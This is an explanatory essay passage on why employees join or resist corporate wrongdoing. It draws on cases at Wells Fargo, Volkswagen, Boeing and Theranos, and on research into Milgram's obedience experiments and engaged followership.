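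A company one standard deviation above the average for target pressure had about three times the odds of a scandal, after adjusting for sector, revenue and number of employees. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 6.3 times. The pattern was similar for scandals listed on Wikipedia but not for Google search results, which also included old scandals and a product called "Scandal".

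The adjustment for sector was crude, because it put 32 financial companies in the same group as makers of consumer goods. Half of the financial companies had a scandal, compared with about 17% of the rest. Bank employees probably also write more about bonuses and targets, so part of the association may come from something else about banking. Some reviewers described fear, and some mentioned colleagues who lost their jobs for objecting. But the researchers chose these passages to illustrate their explanation, so the passages don't show how common such treatment was.

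*Toxic Corporate Culture* (2018), by Benjamin van Rooij and Adam Fine, compares BP, Volkswagen and the American bank Wells Fargo. BP was responsible for a refinery explosion that killed 15 people in 2005 and had leased the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where another explosion killed 11 in 2010. Van Rooij and Fine used ideas from criminology, anthropology and psychology to analyse what was already known about each company. They concluded that a culture can be harmful without openly favouring crime, for example by excusing rule-breaking, obstructing people who try to comply, or contradicting the company's stated values in practice. They doubted that new leaders or new incentives would be enough to fix such a culture. However, they studied only companies that had been involved in scandals.

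Wells Fargo is the clearest case of goal pressure. Its managers wanted each household to hold eight of the bank's products, and branch staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for this in the five years to 2016. Some former employees said they had lost their jobs after calling its ethics hotline. A law firm working for the bank's independent directors reported in 2017 that misconduct had risen as the sales goals became harder to reach. This comparison over time is more informative than a comparison between companies, because much else about the bank stayed the same. However, the number of cases also depended on how hard the bank looked for them.

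### Volkswagen's targets and its feared bosses

In December 2015, Volkswagen's chairman, Hans Dieter Pötsch, traced the diesel scandal to a 2005 decision to promote diesel cars heavily in the United States. Engineers then found no legal way to meet the NOx limits within the time and budget they had, he said. By this account, they could have met the target legally if the company had been willing to extend the schedule or spend more.

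Volkswagen's head of engine development approved the defeat device in 2006, so the decision cannot have been caused by the later sales target that commentators often blame. That target was part of "Strategy 2018", which Volkswagen adopted after Martin Winterkorn became chief executive in January 2007. The company planned to become the world's largest carmaker by selling more than 10 million vehicles a year, which involved roughly tripling American sales. The strategy may have made it harder for managers to abandon the American diesel later.

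Volkswagen's reputation for fear predates the strategy. Ferdinand Piëch ran the company from 1993 to 2002 and then chaired its supervisory board until 2015. Bob Lutz, an executive at rival carmakers, recalled asking him how Volkswagen had achieved such narrow gaps between body panels. Piëch replied that he had given the engineers and managers responsible six weeks to produce better ones, or he would replace them all. Lutz was talking about a competitor and told the story after the scandal broke, but it is a fair example of how a boss can set a hard target and threaten to punish failure in a single meeting.

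Winterkorn was also known for his attention to detail. A video from the 2011 Frankfurt motor show shows him adjusting the steering wheel of a Hyundai and demanding to know why it made no noise when Volkswagen's did. The clip shows that he was exacting, but not that he punished people for bad news. A more relevant account comes from a former Volkswagen executive, who told Reuters in 2015 that people's pulses rose before they met Winterkorn, and that he could become loud and demeaning when they brought him problems.

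Fear could explain only part of what happened in the engine department. The employees who objected in 2006 and 2013 were not too afraid to speak to their own managers. Fear might better explain why those managers did not tell the board that the American diesel could not be built as planned, but the facts Volkswagen admitted in 2017 don't include what any manager was afraid of.

### Boeing's promise and its safety representatives

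Boeing promised that pilots of the older 737 could fly the MAX without simulator training, which limited what engineers could design. Rick Ludtke, who worked on the cockpit, told the New York Times in 2019 that managers would not accept any design that made simulator training necessary. According to the House committee's investigation, the schedule was also tight, and managers had a countdown clock in a conference room.

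Boeing might have been able to keep this promise honestly. But Mark Forkner expected to be blamed if the company failed to keep it, so he had a personal reason to avoid finding out whether it could.

The best evidence of wider pressure is an internal survey that the House committee obtained. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the authorised representatives who did certification work for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. These employees were supposed to put the regulator's requirements first, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

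The survey doesn't show that any of them approved something they thought unsafe, and it was not limited to the MAX. It may also understate the fear, since people worried about reprisals have reason to be careful in a company survey. But the representative who questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor seems to have received reassurance rather than threats, and reassurance can also end a discussion.

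Punishment can be subtle. In 2024 an expert panel set up under an American law reported that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising how the representatives were supervised. But the panel thought retaliation was still possible through decisions about salaries and who would be furloughed first.

### People under pressure who did not cheat

Other carmakers wanted to sell diesels in the United States under the same NOx limits. Honda planned one and dropped it in 2008. Mazda promised American buyers a diesel in the early 2010s but postponed it repeatedly because its engineers could not combine clean exhaust with the performance they wanted. It began selling one only in 2019. Volkswagen could also have waited or given up instead of cheating. Mazda's managers may have been easier to approach with bad news, or its engineers may have had no defeat device to copy from a sister company.

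People within the same company also responded differently to pressure. Wells Fargo dismissed roughly one in a hundred branch employees a year for faking sales. Others must have cheated without getting caught, but many missed their targets or resigned instead. Pressure can make cheating more common without being enough to make any particular person cheat.

Pressure better explains why employees stay silent. An employee who expects a manager to reject bad news has little reason to repeat it, and an objection may get no further than the manager who first hears it. Pressure can also help explain when misconduct happens. In the 2004 experiment, students cheated most when they were one word short of their goal, and at Volkswagen the argument over the defeat device reopened in 2007, when technical problems threatened the project.

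Fear of managers is much worse at explaining who devised the cheat. The students only had to tick a box, and a Wells Fargo banker could open a false account alone, so thousands of people under similar pressure could each come up with the same solution. Volkswagen's engineers needed someone to suggest adapting Audi's software, others to make it work on a different engine, and a manager to approve it. Fear did not require anyone to propose the software, because a frightened engineer could have kept quiet and let the project fail.

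## Partial knowledge and protest in the Theranos laboratory

Keeping quiet does more harm in a medical laboratory than on a bad engineering project, which may just fail, because the laboratory's machines keep producing results that doctors act on. At Theranos, people at several levels of the laboratory noticed problems and complained, yet the company reported results from its own device for almost two years. Few of these people saw the whole problem, so their conduct is easier to understand when we know what each of them had seen.

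### What a laboratory has to check

American rules require a clinical laboratory to do four things:

1. It validates each test by measuring many samples, to establish how accurate the results are and how much they vary.
2. On each day of testing, staff first run a control, a sample whose value they already know. If the reading falls outside an agreed range, they have to deal with the cause before they test patients.
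3. Several times a year, staff test samples from an outside body without knowing the right answers. In this proficiency testing, they must treat the samples as they treat patients' blood.
4. A qualified director approves the procedures and is responsible for the results.

A working machine will sometimes fail a control by chance. If the acceptable range extends two standard deviations either side of the average, as is common, this will happen about one time in 20. A much higher failure rate suggests a fault in the machine, the chemicals or the way staff work.

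### How often the device failed

Theranos's device, the Edison, ran only 12 kinds of test on patients, and the company used other manufacturers' machines for the rest. Erika Cheung, who joined straight from university, worked on the Edison from October 2013 to April 2014. She testified that about one in four of its quality-control tests failed, according to Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's appeal ruling, reprinted in *Appendix* (2026), a filing with the US Supreme Court. When a device failed, staff tested patients on another one, but Cheung reasoned that switching would not help if all the devices shared a fault.

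Federal inspectors later found a similar failure rate. Fortune (2016) reported that 29% of the control checks on Theranos's devices in October 2014 fell outside the company's own limits, and that Theranos kept using the devices. The two figures cover different periods and come from people with different motives, so the problem was probably not confined to Cheung's shifts.

The inspectors came from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees blood laboratories. According to CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company, the laboratory had no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, though it had been testing patients since the previous autumn. Staff ran controls during those months, but they apparently had no set rule on how many to run or what counted as a failure, which would have made it harder to accuse a manager of breaking the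 rules.

### Getting a result anyway

Staff could repeat a control until it passed. In *Another thing about Theranos*, Sten Westgard quotes the inspectors' findings on a blood-clotting test that ran on an ordinary commercial machine. On 7 April 2015 staff ran one control six times before they got an acceptable value, and on 8 September they ran it 12 times without getting one. The control was too low on 32 of 69 days, though chance would explain only one or two, and on 23 of those 32 days nobody ran it again. A pass after many attempts is weak evidence that a machine works. For example, a faulty machine that passes 30% of the time would have an 88% chance of passing at least once in six attempts.

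Cheung also testified that staff deleted outlying readings so that controls on the Edison would pass. Suppose a control has a true value of 100 and the average of six readings must fall between 90 and 110. Readings of 94, 98, 103, 107, 136 and 140 average 113, which fails. Without the two highest, the average is 100.5, which passes. A laboratory can legitimately discard outliers under a rule fixed and tested in advance. But if staff use the known answer to choose which readings to drop, they learn nothing about how the device will perform on a patient, whose true value nobody knows. Theranos pointed out in January 2016 that the inspectors had made no finding that it deleted quality-control data, so this allegation rests mainly on testimony.

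For many other tests, Theranos modified commercial machines to test blood from a fingertip. The machines needed more liquid than a fingertip yields, so staff diluted the samples. Dilution magnifies errors. If staff dilute blood to a tenth of its strength, they have to multiply the reading by ten, which also multiplies any error by ten. Adam Rosendorff, a laboratory director, testified that red blood cells also burst more often in fingertip samples, which interfered with the measurements.

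The company also loosened its written standards. When the inspectors visited, its validation plan allowed repeated measurements of a sample to have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of up to 15%, or 20% at the extremes of a test's range. CMS found that the plan Theranos submitted in February 2016 raised these limits to 20% and 25% without explanation. The variation in the company's own data ran from 18.7% to 63.8%, so most of that range was above even the new limits.

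The failures on ordinary machines make it harder to attribute the Edison's poor results to the device itself. Westgard took them as a sign that the staff could not run standard equipment properly, and Holmes likewise blamed laboratory practice for the Edison's results. She may have been partly right, but a laboratory run that badly would also have struggled to show that the Edison worked.

### What the directors and scientists knew

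The first protests came before the launch. *Brief for the United States as Appellee*, by the federal prosecutors Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar (2023), summarises the testimony of Surekha Gangakhedkar, a long-serving Theranos scientist. In the summer of 2013 Holmes pressed the scientists to validate tests quickly because she had promised the pharmacy chain Walgreens a September launch. By the launch date they had validated no tests for patients on any version of the device. Several scientists felt they had to resign. When they raised concerns, Holmes replied that she had a promise to keep and little choice but to go ahead.

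Rosendorff became laboratory director in April 2013 and told Holmes before the launch that the company's own tests weren't ready. He stayed for another 14 months and approved tests for use on patients. Under cross-examination, he said he had never offered one he thought inaccurate or unreliable. But he also had to explain strange results to doctors, and complaints kept coming. One woman with a healthy pregnancy received a result that indicated a miscarriage. Rosendorff took his concerns to Holmes and Balwani and concluded that they cared more about publicity and fundraising than about patients. He resigned in November 2014 because, he said, he felt "pressured to vouch for results" he did not trust.

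Rosendorff testified that he approved the tests and that he thought the device had serious problems. These can both be true if he lost confidence gradually. A director can approve a test because of its validation report, attribute the first complaint to a bad sample and the second to a clerical error, and lose confidence only when he can no longer explain them all. The defence argued instead that Rosendorff was a poor director who had stopped trying.

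Mark Pandori, another laboratory director, noticed that the laboratory ran its proficiency tests on commercial machines, while some patients' samples went through the Edison. The tests therefore checked only the commercial machines, which nobody doubted. When staff ran the same samples on both kinds of machine, Pandori found large differences, although he told the jury that only an expert would recognise them as large.

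After Rosendorff left, Theranos appointed Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, as laboratory director. According to Colthurst and colleagues, Dhawan visited twice and worked about ten hours in all.

Holmes hired Kingshuk Das in December 2015 to run the laboratory, and he had to answer the inspectors. He went through the control data for 2014 and 2015, much of which his predecessors could also have studied, and told Holmes that the Edisons had apparently not worked properly from the beginning. The device had detected a substance in women's blood that should appear only in men's. In March 2016 Theranos voided every Edison result from those two years, between 50,000 and 60,000 of them. Das's team concluded that any of these results might have been wrong and that nobody could work out which ones were.

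Das could condemn the tests more easily than Rosendorff could, because Holmes had hired him to look for faults and he had approved none of the tests himself. By then CMS had also declared that the laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy", which made it much harder for managers to dismiss his findings.

### Secrecy that somebody planned

Some of this ignorance resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, which nobody plans. Holmes's lawyers said Theranos had produced at least eight million patient results. If so, the voided results were less than 1% of the total, and many employees could have worked there for years without handling a result from the Edison.

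But managers also kept people apart on purpose. In his 2018 book *Bad Blood*, John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company, writes that Holmes discouraged the engineers who built an early device from talking to the chemists who developed its tests. When the device gave a bad reading, the engineers couldn't tell whether the fault was theirs. Carreyrou also writes that the laboratory later kept its commercial machines and its Edisons in separate rooms. Prosecutors say Holmes deceived regulators in 2013 by directing them along a route that passed only the commercial machines.

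Companies have honest reasons to restrict information. Theranos regarded its modified machines as a trade secret, and Holmes's lawyers argued that the company had told regulators about them. Staff signed confidentiality agreements, as they do at most technology companies. But trade secrecy does not explain the demonstrations, whose organisers wanted important visitors to believe something false. The visitors gave blood in a room with a Theranos device that appeared to be analysing it. Nguyen recounts that the device was running a "null protocol" and that staff tested some of the samples elsewhere on other companies' machines.

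One way to tell planned secrecy from unplanned secrecy is to see how others react when somebody tries to combine what different people know. If nobody planned the secrecy, colleagues may be too busy to help or may not see the point, but they have no reason to interfere. In spring 2015 Holmes and Balwani worked out that Carreyrou's sources included Rosendorff, Cheung and Tyler Shultz, another former employee. Holmes then tried to silence them by threatening lawsuits. At trial she admitted she had been aggressive and said she regretted it.

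Holmes made these threats after all three had left, so the threats can't explain why people kept working in 2013 and 2014. They may have discouraged others from coming forward in 2015. Before then, people probably kept quiet more because of the confidentiality agreements, and because each had only part of the evidence, which made it hard to prove anything.

### Between suspicion and knowledge

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Courts can then treat them as if they had known.

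The second condition is hard to meet. An associate who sees three failed controls in a week and decides not to ask about the fourth has a suspicion and is avoiding an unpleasant conversation, but has done nothing to stay ignorant. A manager who tells staff to stop sending failure reports, because the reports would force a decision, comes much closer to meeting it. Most people with suspicions are probably more like the associate, and the law barely covers them. Cheung and Rosendorff were not blind in either sense, since both asked questions and pursued the answers.

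It also doesn't take much expertise to become suspicious. Balwani argued on appeal that Cheung was not qualified to say the Edison was unreliable. The judges disagreed, borrowing the trial judge's analogy that anyone who sees several toasters of the same model burn bread on normal settings can infer that something is wrong with the model. An expert might be able to identify the fault, but a new graduate could see enough to stop trusting the results.

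People who suspect something can reassure themselves that somebody more senior has checked. In a laboratory this is usually reasonable, because the rules make the director responsible so that associates don't have to validate every test. At Theranos, associates could rely on the director's approval, and the director relied on data that other scientists had helped to produce. Holmes in turn relied on the director, Rosendorff. Her lawyers argued repeatedly that he was legally responsible for the results, so she could not have intended to deceive patients about them. Everyone could point to someone else's signature, but the arrangement was safe only if at least one of the people signing had actually checked.

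Dhawan worked ten hours in total as director, so he can't have looked at much. The testimony doesn't establish that he suspected the device was faulty, so he may not have been wilfully blind, but his appointment let everyone else rely on his name. The same problem arose when Theranos tried to reassure its regulator, CMS, by promising that a director would review each verification of a test. Theranos enclosed a blank form for these reviews, and the inspectors thought the director had already signed it.

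### The belief that it would soon work

Holmes's lawyers offered a more sympathetic explanation. According to Courthouse News, one said in his opening statement that "failure is not the same thing as fraud", and another argued on appeal that many good people at Theranos believed they had good technology, and that Holmes believed it too.

Some evidence supported this. A senior scientist told Holmes in 2010 that data on a newer device showed it could match a traditional laboratory. The US Food and Drug Administration approved one test on that device, for a herpes virus, in 2015. The company held nearly 150 American patents, and Holmes never sold a share. Even Gangakhedkar, who resigned over the launch, gave testimony that the defence took as evidence that Holmes believed the machines worked well.

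This may well be most of the explanation for research scientists. Prototypes normally fail at first, and their job was to improve them. But Theranos never used the newer device to test patients, so confidence in it was no reason to trust a result from the Edison. Clinical laboratory staff who believed the technology would work in a year still had to decide whether to send out each day's results.

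Holmes's own belief is harder to judge. She might sincerely have expected success, but she made claims to investors about what the device could already do. She also admitted putting drug companies' logos on favourable reports that Theranos had written. Expecting success would not make those reports honest, although it may have made them easier to excuse.

### The verdicts and appeals

Balwani's jury convicted him of defrauding patients, while Holmes's jury acquitted her of that charge, perhaps because the evidence tied him more closely to the laboratory, which he oversaw. The juries also heard different witnesses, and Das testified only against Holmes.

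The appeals court upheld both sets of convictions in February 2025. Nguyen agreed with the defence that parts of the testimony from Das, Rosendorff and Pandori were expert opinion, which the prosecution should have presented under stricter rules. She found the errors harmless because all three would have qualified as experts and there was plenty of other evidence. The court also upheld an order for Holmes and Balwani to repay $452 million, mostly to investors. It denied Holmes a rehearing in 2025 and denied Balwani one that December. Balwani petitioned the Supreme Court in May 2026, which declined to hear his case, according to Law360.

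Holmes has asked the Trump administration to shorten her sentence of just over 11 years. In January 2026 she had almost six years left (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). By September officials had scheduled her move to a halfway house for 23 August 2027 (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027*, 2026).

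## Obedience to authority or belief in the cause

A Theranos associate who released a doubtful result could point to the laboratory director's signature, and a Volkswagen programmer could point to the head of engine development. Psychologists disagree about why people go along with superiors. One explanation is that people obey orders because they come from an authority. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher prefer another, engaged followership, in which people harm others because they identify with a leader and believe in the leader's cause. Both sides draw much of their evidence from experiments that Stanley Milgram began at Yale University in 1961.

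### What Milgram did

Milgram recruited volunteers for what he told them was a study of punishment and learning. A session went like this:

1. The volunteer met a second volunteer, who was really an actor. A rigged draw made the actor the "learner" and the real volunteer the "teacher".
2. The experimenter wired the learner up in another room and sat the teacher at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts.
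3. The teacher tested the learner's memory of word pairs. Each wrong answer earned a shock 15 volts stronger than the last.
4. The learner, who received no shocks, followed a script. At 150 volts he said his heart was bothering him and demanded to be let out, and by 330 volts he was screaming.
5. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four prompts: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

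In the best-known version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 people continued to 450 volts, the highest shock they believed they could give. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) reports that psychiatrists had predicted only about one person in a thousand would.

Milgram ran more than 20 versions, and the proportion who went to the end varied from none to everyone. These are some of the results he reported:

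| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, protests audible | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter left and gave instructions by telephone | about 20% |
| Commercial premises in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 48% |
| Instructions came from someone with no academic standing | 20% |

Obedience also fell sharply when two people posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue. The effect of the setting is less certain than the others, because a drop from 65% to 48% could be due to chance with only 40 people in each version.

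### The agentic state

Milgram thought that people facing an authority can enter an "agentic state", in which they stop feeling responsible for what they do, concentrate on doing the task properly and lose sight of what it does to the victim. He described such a person as "an instrument carrying out the wishes of others" (quoted in Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022, *Engaged followership and toxic science*). This state would explain why obedience fell when the experimenter left the room and his hold on people weakened.

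In the recordings, however, many participants still showed concern for the learner. They argued with the experimenter, asked him to check on the learner, or tried to help by saying the right answer more loudly. When the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had asked for and assured him that they were increasing them.

Milgram also asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. According to *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), those who had gone to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski still defend the agentic state, and point out that people may have felt much less responsible while the experimenter was prompting them than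 they did afterwards. That is possible, so the best direct measure of the agentic state neither confirms it nor rules it out.

### The order that made people stop

According to Haslam and Reicher, Milgram's participants felt torn between the experimenter and the learner, and continued if they identified more with the experimenter and his science. Those who continued believed they were causing pain but thought the research made it worthwhile.

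The best-known evidence for this comes from the four prompts. Participants nearly always refused when they heard the last one, "You have no other choice", even though it is the only one that is plainly an order and should have worked best if people were simply obeying orders. Haslam, Reicher and Millard restaged the experiment with 14 professional actors, who played characters they had developed and did not know what the study would involve. Ten heard the fourth prompt, and nine of them stopped immediately.

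But anyone who hears the fourth prompt has already resisted three others, and might have refused whatever came next. Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), in *Nothing by mere authority*, avoided this problem by giving different people different prompts. The order was again the least effective, and the appeal to the needs of the experiment worked best. However, their participants were choosing unpleasant adjectives to describe groups of people in photographs, which is very different from giving electric shocks to a man who says he has a bad heart.

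Grzyb and Dolinski also question whether the first three prompts were really requests. An engineer whose manager asks, "Could you look at this before Friday?" knows it is an instruction. They add that the fourth prompt contradicted an assurance that participants could leave whenever they liked, which would annoy people regardless of why they had continued until then. Responses to the prompts therefore show that a blunt order can backfire, but not that people took the polite ones as requests they could refuse.

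### Measuring belief in the cause

After the restaging, the actors rated how far their characters had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Those whose characters identified more with the experimenter than with the learner tended to go on to stronger shocks (a correlation of 0.56 with the strongest shock given). The link was stronger for identification with the learner, which had a correlation of −0.59 with the strongest shock. The correlation for identification with the experimenter was 0.36, which could be chance in a group of 14. If the result holds more widely, failing to identify with the victim may matter more than identifying with the leader.

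Birney and colleagues varied the cause that participants thought they were serving. They asked 198 postgraduates to pick a negative word for each of 30 groups, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in a park. Those who thought the study would advance neuroscience got through 22.8 groups on average, compared with 18.1 for those who thought it would advance social science. The researchers had expected participants to see neuroscience as more like real science and so to be more loyal to it.

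The effect did not hold up well. In a second study the averages were 27.5 and 25.8, but only after the researchers excluded 124 of the 520 participants because they were not confident these people had understood the task. With everyone included, the difference disappeared. A third study, with 382 people, found no difference either. Birney and colleagues suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then. They had anticipated that the pandemic might affect the results, and participants did rate the two sciences as equally important. But nobody has yet shown that the effect returns outside the pandemic.

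Grzyb and Dolinski cite another result that is hard to explain by belief in the cause. In a version of Milgram's experiment that presented the memory test as commercial marketing research, people obeyed just as often as when they thought it was for science. They could have identified with the marketing project instead, but if people identify with whatever project they are given, belief in the cause explains little about why they obey.

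### What participants said afterwards

Milgram later mailed a questionnaire to 800 participants, and Haslam and three colleagues found the replies in his archive at Yale. Of those who answered, 44% said they were "very glad" to have taken part and 64% said it had not bothered them at all once it was over, according to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*. Haslam's team took the replies as a sign that people had believed in the research.

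The questionnaire came with a report explaining the deception and why it had been necessary. When people answered, they already knew that they had hurt nobody and had a flattering reason for what they had done. So Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz turned to interviews that Milgram's team recorded straight after the sessions. Birney and colleagues note that only 11 of 46 participants said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important. About seven in ten said at some point that the learner was not really being harmed, and some reasoned that the experimenter would have stopped them if the harm were serious. Hollander and Turowetz concluded that the behaviour was "more complex than engaged followership at present allows", the British Psychological Society reported.

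The interviews are also biased. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) describes research showing that the interviewers kept pressing people until they explained themselves in terms of obedience. That could have kept them from giving other explanations, including belief in science.

Lönnqvist also points out that accounts of the experiments usually omit how many participants doubted that the shocks were real. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, about 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were real, and another 24% had some doubts but thought they probably were. Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that sceptics tended to give stronger shocks than believers. The 65% figure therefore includes people who may have thought they were hurting no one, and it overstates how many would knowingly torture a stranger. It's hard to say by how much, because some participants may have claimed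 to have seen through the trick to excuse what they did.

### Replications and recordings

In 2009, Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment, stopping at 150 volts to keep it ethical. In Milgram's version, 33 of 40 people (82.5%) had gone past that point, and 26 of those 33 had gone to 450 volts. In Burger's, 70% were ready to continue when he stopped them. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* treats the two results as largely consistent. Burger's shortened version can't show how many people would still go to 450 volts, or why.

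Grzyb and Dolinski used a similar procedure in Poland to test whether feeling responsible for the learner makes people less obedient. Half of their 80 participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner before testing him. Of these, 77.5% went to 150 volts, compared with 90% of those who only tested him. That difference could be chance, but the participants who had taught the learner also needed prompting from the experimenter more often, and this difference was statistically significant. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that engaged followership could have predicted either outcome, because teaching might strengthen a person's attachment to the research or to the learner.

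*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes the newest evidence. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings to see whether participants followed the five steps required for each shock. None of those who went to 450 volts kept to the procedure throughout. On average they broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for people who eventually refused, up to the point where they stopped. Most often, the obedient participants read out the next question while the learner was still screaming, so he could not hear it and was bound to get it wrong.

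This fits neither theory well. Someone who cared about the science should have protected the memory test, and someone in an agentic state should have been concentrating on the instructions. Perhaps participants were so distressed that they rushed to finish the session, but the tapes can't confirm this because they record only what people said and did.

Some participants may simply have found it too hard to refuse to the experimenter's face. Grzyb and Dolinski report that in versions where people could stop without clashing with him directly, about 11% went to the end on average, compared with about 55% where they could not. This would also explain why some people gave weaker shocks and lied to him about it on the telephone. The experimenter did not need to be forceful. According to Medical Xpress (2021), Kaposi studied 140 sessions and found that the experimenter hardly tried to motivate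 or coerce anyone, and that people tended to leave when he argued with them.

### What each theory predicts about engineers

Applied to a company, the two theories lead to different expectations:

| Situation | Obedience | Engaged followership |
|---|---|---|
| A manager gives a blunt order | Staff comply | Staff who felt like partners may resent it and refuse |
| The manager stops checking | Staff do less | Staff carry on while they still believe in the project |
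| The scheme runs into a problem | Staff wait for instructions | Staff find a solution themselves |
| The manager has second thoughts | Staff stop | Staff may argue for going on |

The second row is a weak test of which theory is right. Haslam and Reicher argue that people also identify less with an experimenter who has left the room, so both theories can explain why obedience fell after he left.

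Initiative is more informative, because it counts against passive obedience. *Questioning authority*, by Haslam, Reicher and Birney, draws on the historian Ian Kershaw's argument that Nazi officials were "working towards the Führer", meaning they acted creatively in ways they thought Hitler would want. Adolf Eichmann was not just following orders when he challenged his superior, Heinrich Himmler, for wavering over deporting the Jews of Hungary. But initiative doesn't prove belief, because people also show it when they want a promotion, enjoy a technical problem or fear being caught.

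### James Liang's plea for leniency

When the Volkswagen engineer James Liang faced sentencing in August 2017, his lawyers portrayed him as a follower who was misguidedly loyal to his employer, not the mastermind. They asked for home detention, while prosecutors recommended three years in prison, according to Autoblog (2017).

Under American law, a boss's orders do not excuse fraud, so having followed them could only have reduced Liang's punishment. Instead, he received a 40-month sentence, longer than prosecutors had requested, and a $200,000 fine. Judge Sean Cox said that Liang had known Volkswagen was cheating and had worked to cover it up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017).

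This answers the question of blame well, but it doesn't explain why Liang took part. Many of Milgram's participants also believed they were hurting someone, and psychologists still disagree about whether they were obeying. The plea by Liang's lawyers doesn't help much either, because they made it to shorten his sentence.

His career is slightly better evidence. After moving to California, he worked at a test facility in Oxnard with the title "Leader of Diesel Competence". Nobody from headquarters in Germany was supervising him in person, yet he went on helping with the deception for years. That counts against the simplest obedience explanation, in which people comply because an authority is in the room, although managers in Germany could still have ended his career.

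Liang can't have been acting out of belief in clean diesel, because he admitted, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, that he and the others knew the cars were not clean. He might have been loyal to the company or to his colleagues, but the court documents don't establish that.

### Engineers who improved the defeat device

*Engaged followership and organisational misconduct* (Neville, 2023) uses Volkswagen as the main example for the theory. The strongest support for this reading is that the engineers who blamed the defeat device for the exhaust failures of 2012 later improved it. People who were only following orders could have just replaced the broken parts.

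It isn't clear how much of this was their own idea. Their managers' order to destroy the explanatory document was a strong hint to continue the concealment, and Volkswagen didn't say in the facts it admitted who first suggested the steering-wheel check. The employees who asked for a decision on that check may have wanted someone else to take responsibility, which would be closer to Milgram's theory. The engineers also had a selfish reason to fix the device, since a wave of exhaust failures might have exposed it.

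The 2015 deletions are also ambiguous. The engineers who took a lawyer's warning as a hint to delete evidence did what they thought the company wanted without being ordered to, as Haslam and Reicher would expect. But some were probably deleting evidence against themselves.

An engineer who pressed reluctant managers to keep cheating, at some risk to himself, would be much better evidence of belief in the cause. The admitted facts don't describe anyone like that. In the disputes they describe, employees raised concerns and managers decided to go ahead.

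### Believers at Theranos

Theranos had a more inspiring cause, because cheap tests from a few drops of blood could have helped a lot of people. Elizabeth Holmes also demanded that employees believe in it. John Carreyrou writes in *Bad Blood* that she once told them she was building a religion and that anyone who did not believe should leave. A speech like that raises the share of believers in a company by persuading some doubters and driving others out.

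The trial testimony rarely shows whether the staff who released patients' results did so because they believed in the technology or because they deferred to the director.

Believing in the mission could also turn people against the company. Someone who joined Theranos to help patients had particular reason to be upset by unreliable results. Haslam and Reicher can explain this by saying that such a person identified with the patients more than with Holmes, as some of Milgram's participants identified with the learner. But the explanation is circular if we infer whom people identified with from what they eventually did. Testing it would require a survey of the staff from before the trouble started, and no such survey of Theranos is known.

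*Engaged Onlooking* (Neville, Haslam and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a proper test, using outsiders. It reports two studies, one of them an experiment, on how identifying with a real company affects people's willingness to condone its corruption. Nobody had ordered these onlookers to do anything, so obedience can't explain their judgements. But excusing a company's fraud is much easier than taking part in it, and even a committed believer may refuse to take part.

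## Why some employees refused when most complied

Most theories of corporate wrongdoing focus on why employees comply, and treat refusal as what happens when the pressure to comply fails. An employee can refuse by telling a colleague or manager that something is wrong, declining a task while staying in the job, resigning, or disclosing the wrongdoing to someone outside the company.

Employees can object, refuse a task, resign or disclose the wrongdoing, and they often do one of these without the others. The Volkswagen engineers who raised concerns in 2006 objected, but nothing on record suggests that any of them resigned or told a regulator. A manager can overrule an objection, give a refused task to someone else and replace anyone who resigns. Disclosure usually carries the most risk, but one person who discloses can sometimes end the scheme.

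### Two graduates at Theranos

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz joined the staff of Theranos soon after university, in autumn 2013, and both left in April 2014. Cheung tested patients' samples in the laboratory and saw the Edison fail its control checks. She complained to her supervisors and then to Ramesh Balwani, and resigned soon afterwards.

Shultz helped measure the Edison's accuracy. John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* describes a trial of its syphilis test that included 66 samples known to be positive. The device detected 65% of them in one run and 80% in another, but the company reported 95%. Shultz complained to New York's health department under a false name, then emailed his analysis to Elizabeth Holmes. Balwani sent back an insulting reply, and Shultz resigned.

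Shultz had outside support from his parents, who spent over $400,000 on lawyers after Theranos threatened to sue him. His grandfather, the former Secretary of State George Shultz, sat on the company's board, but he believed Holmes. Cheung had no comparable financial support, but she and Shultz had each other. Together they tried to persuade his grandfather that the tests were unreliable.

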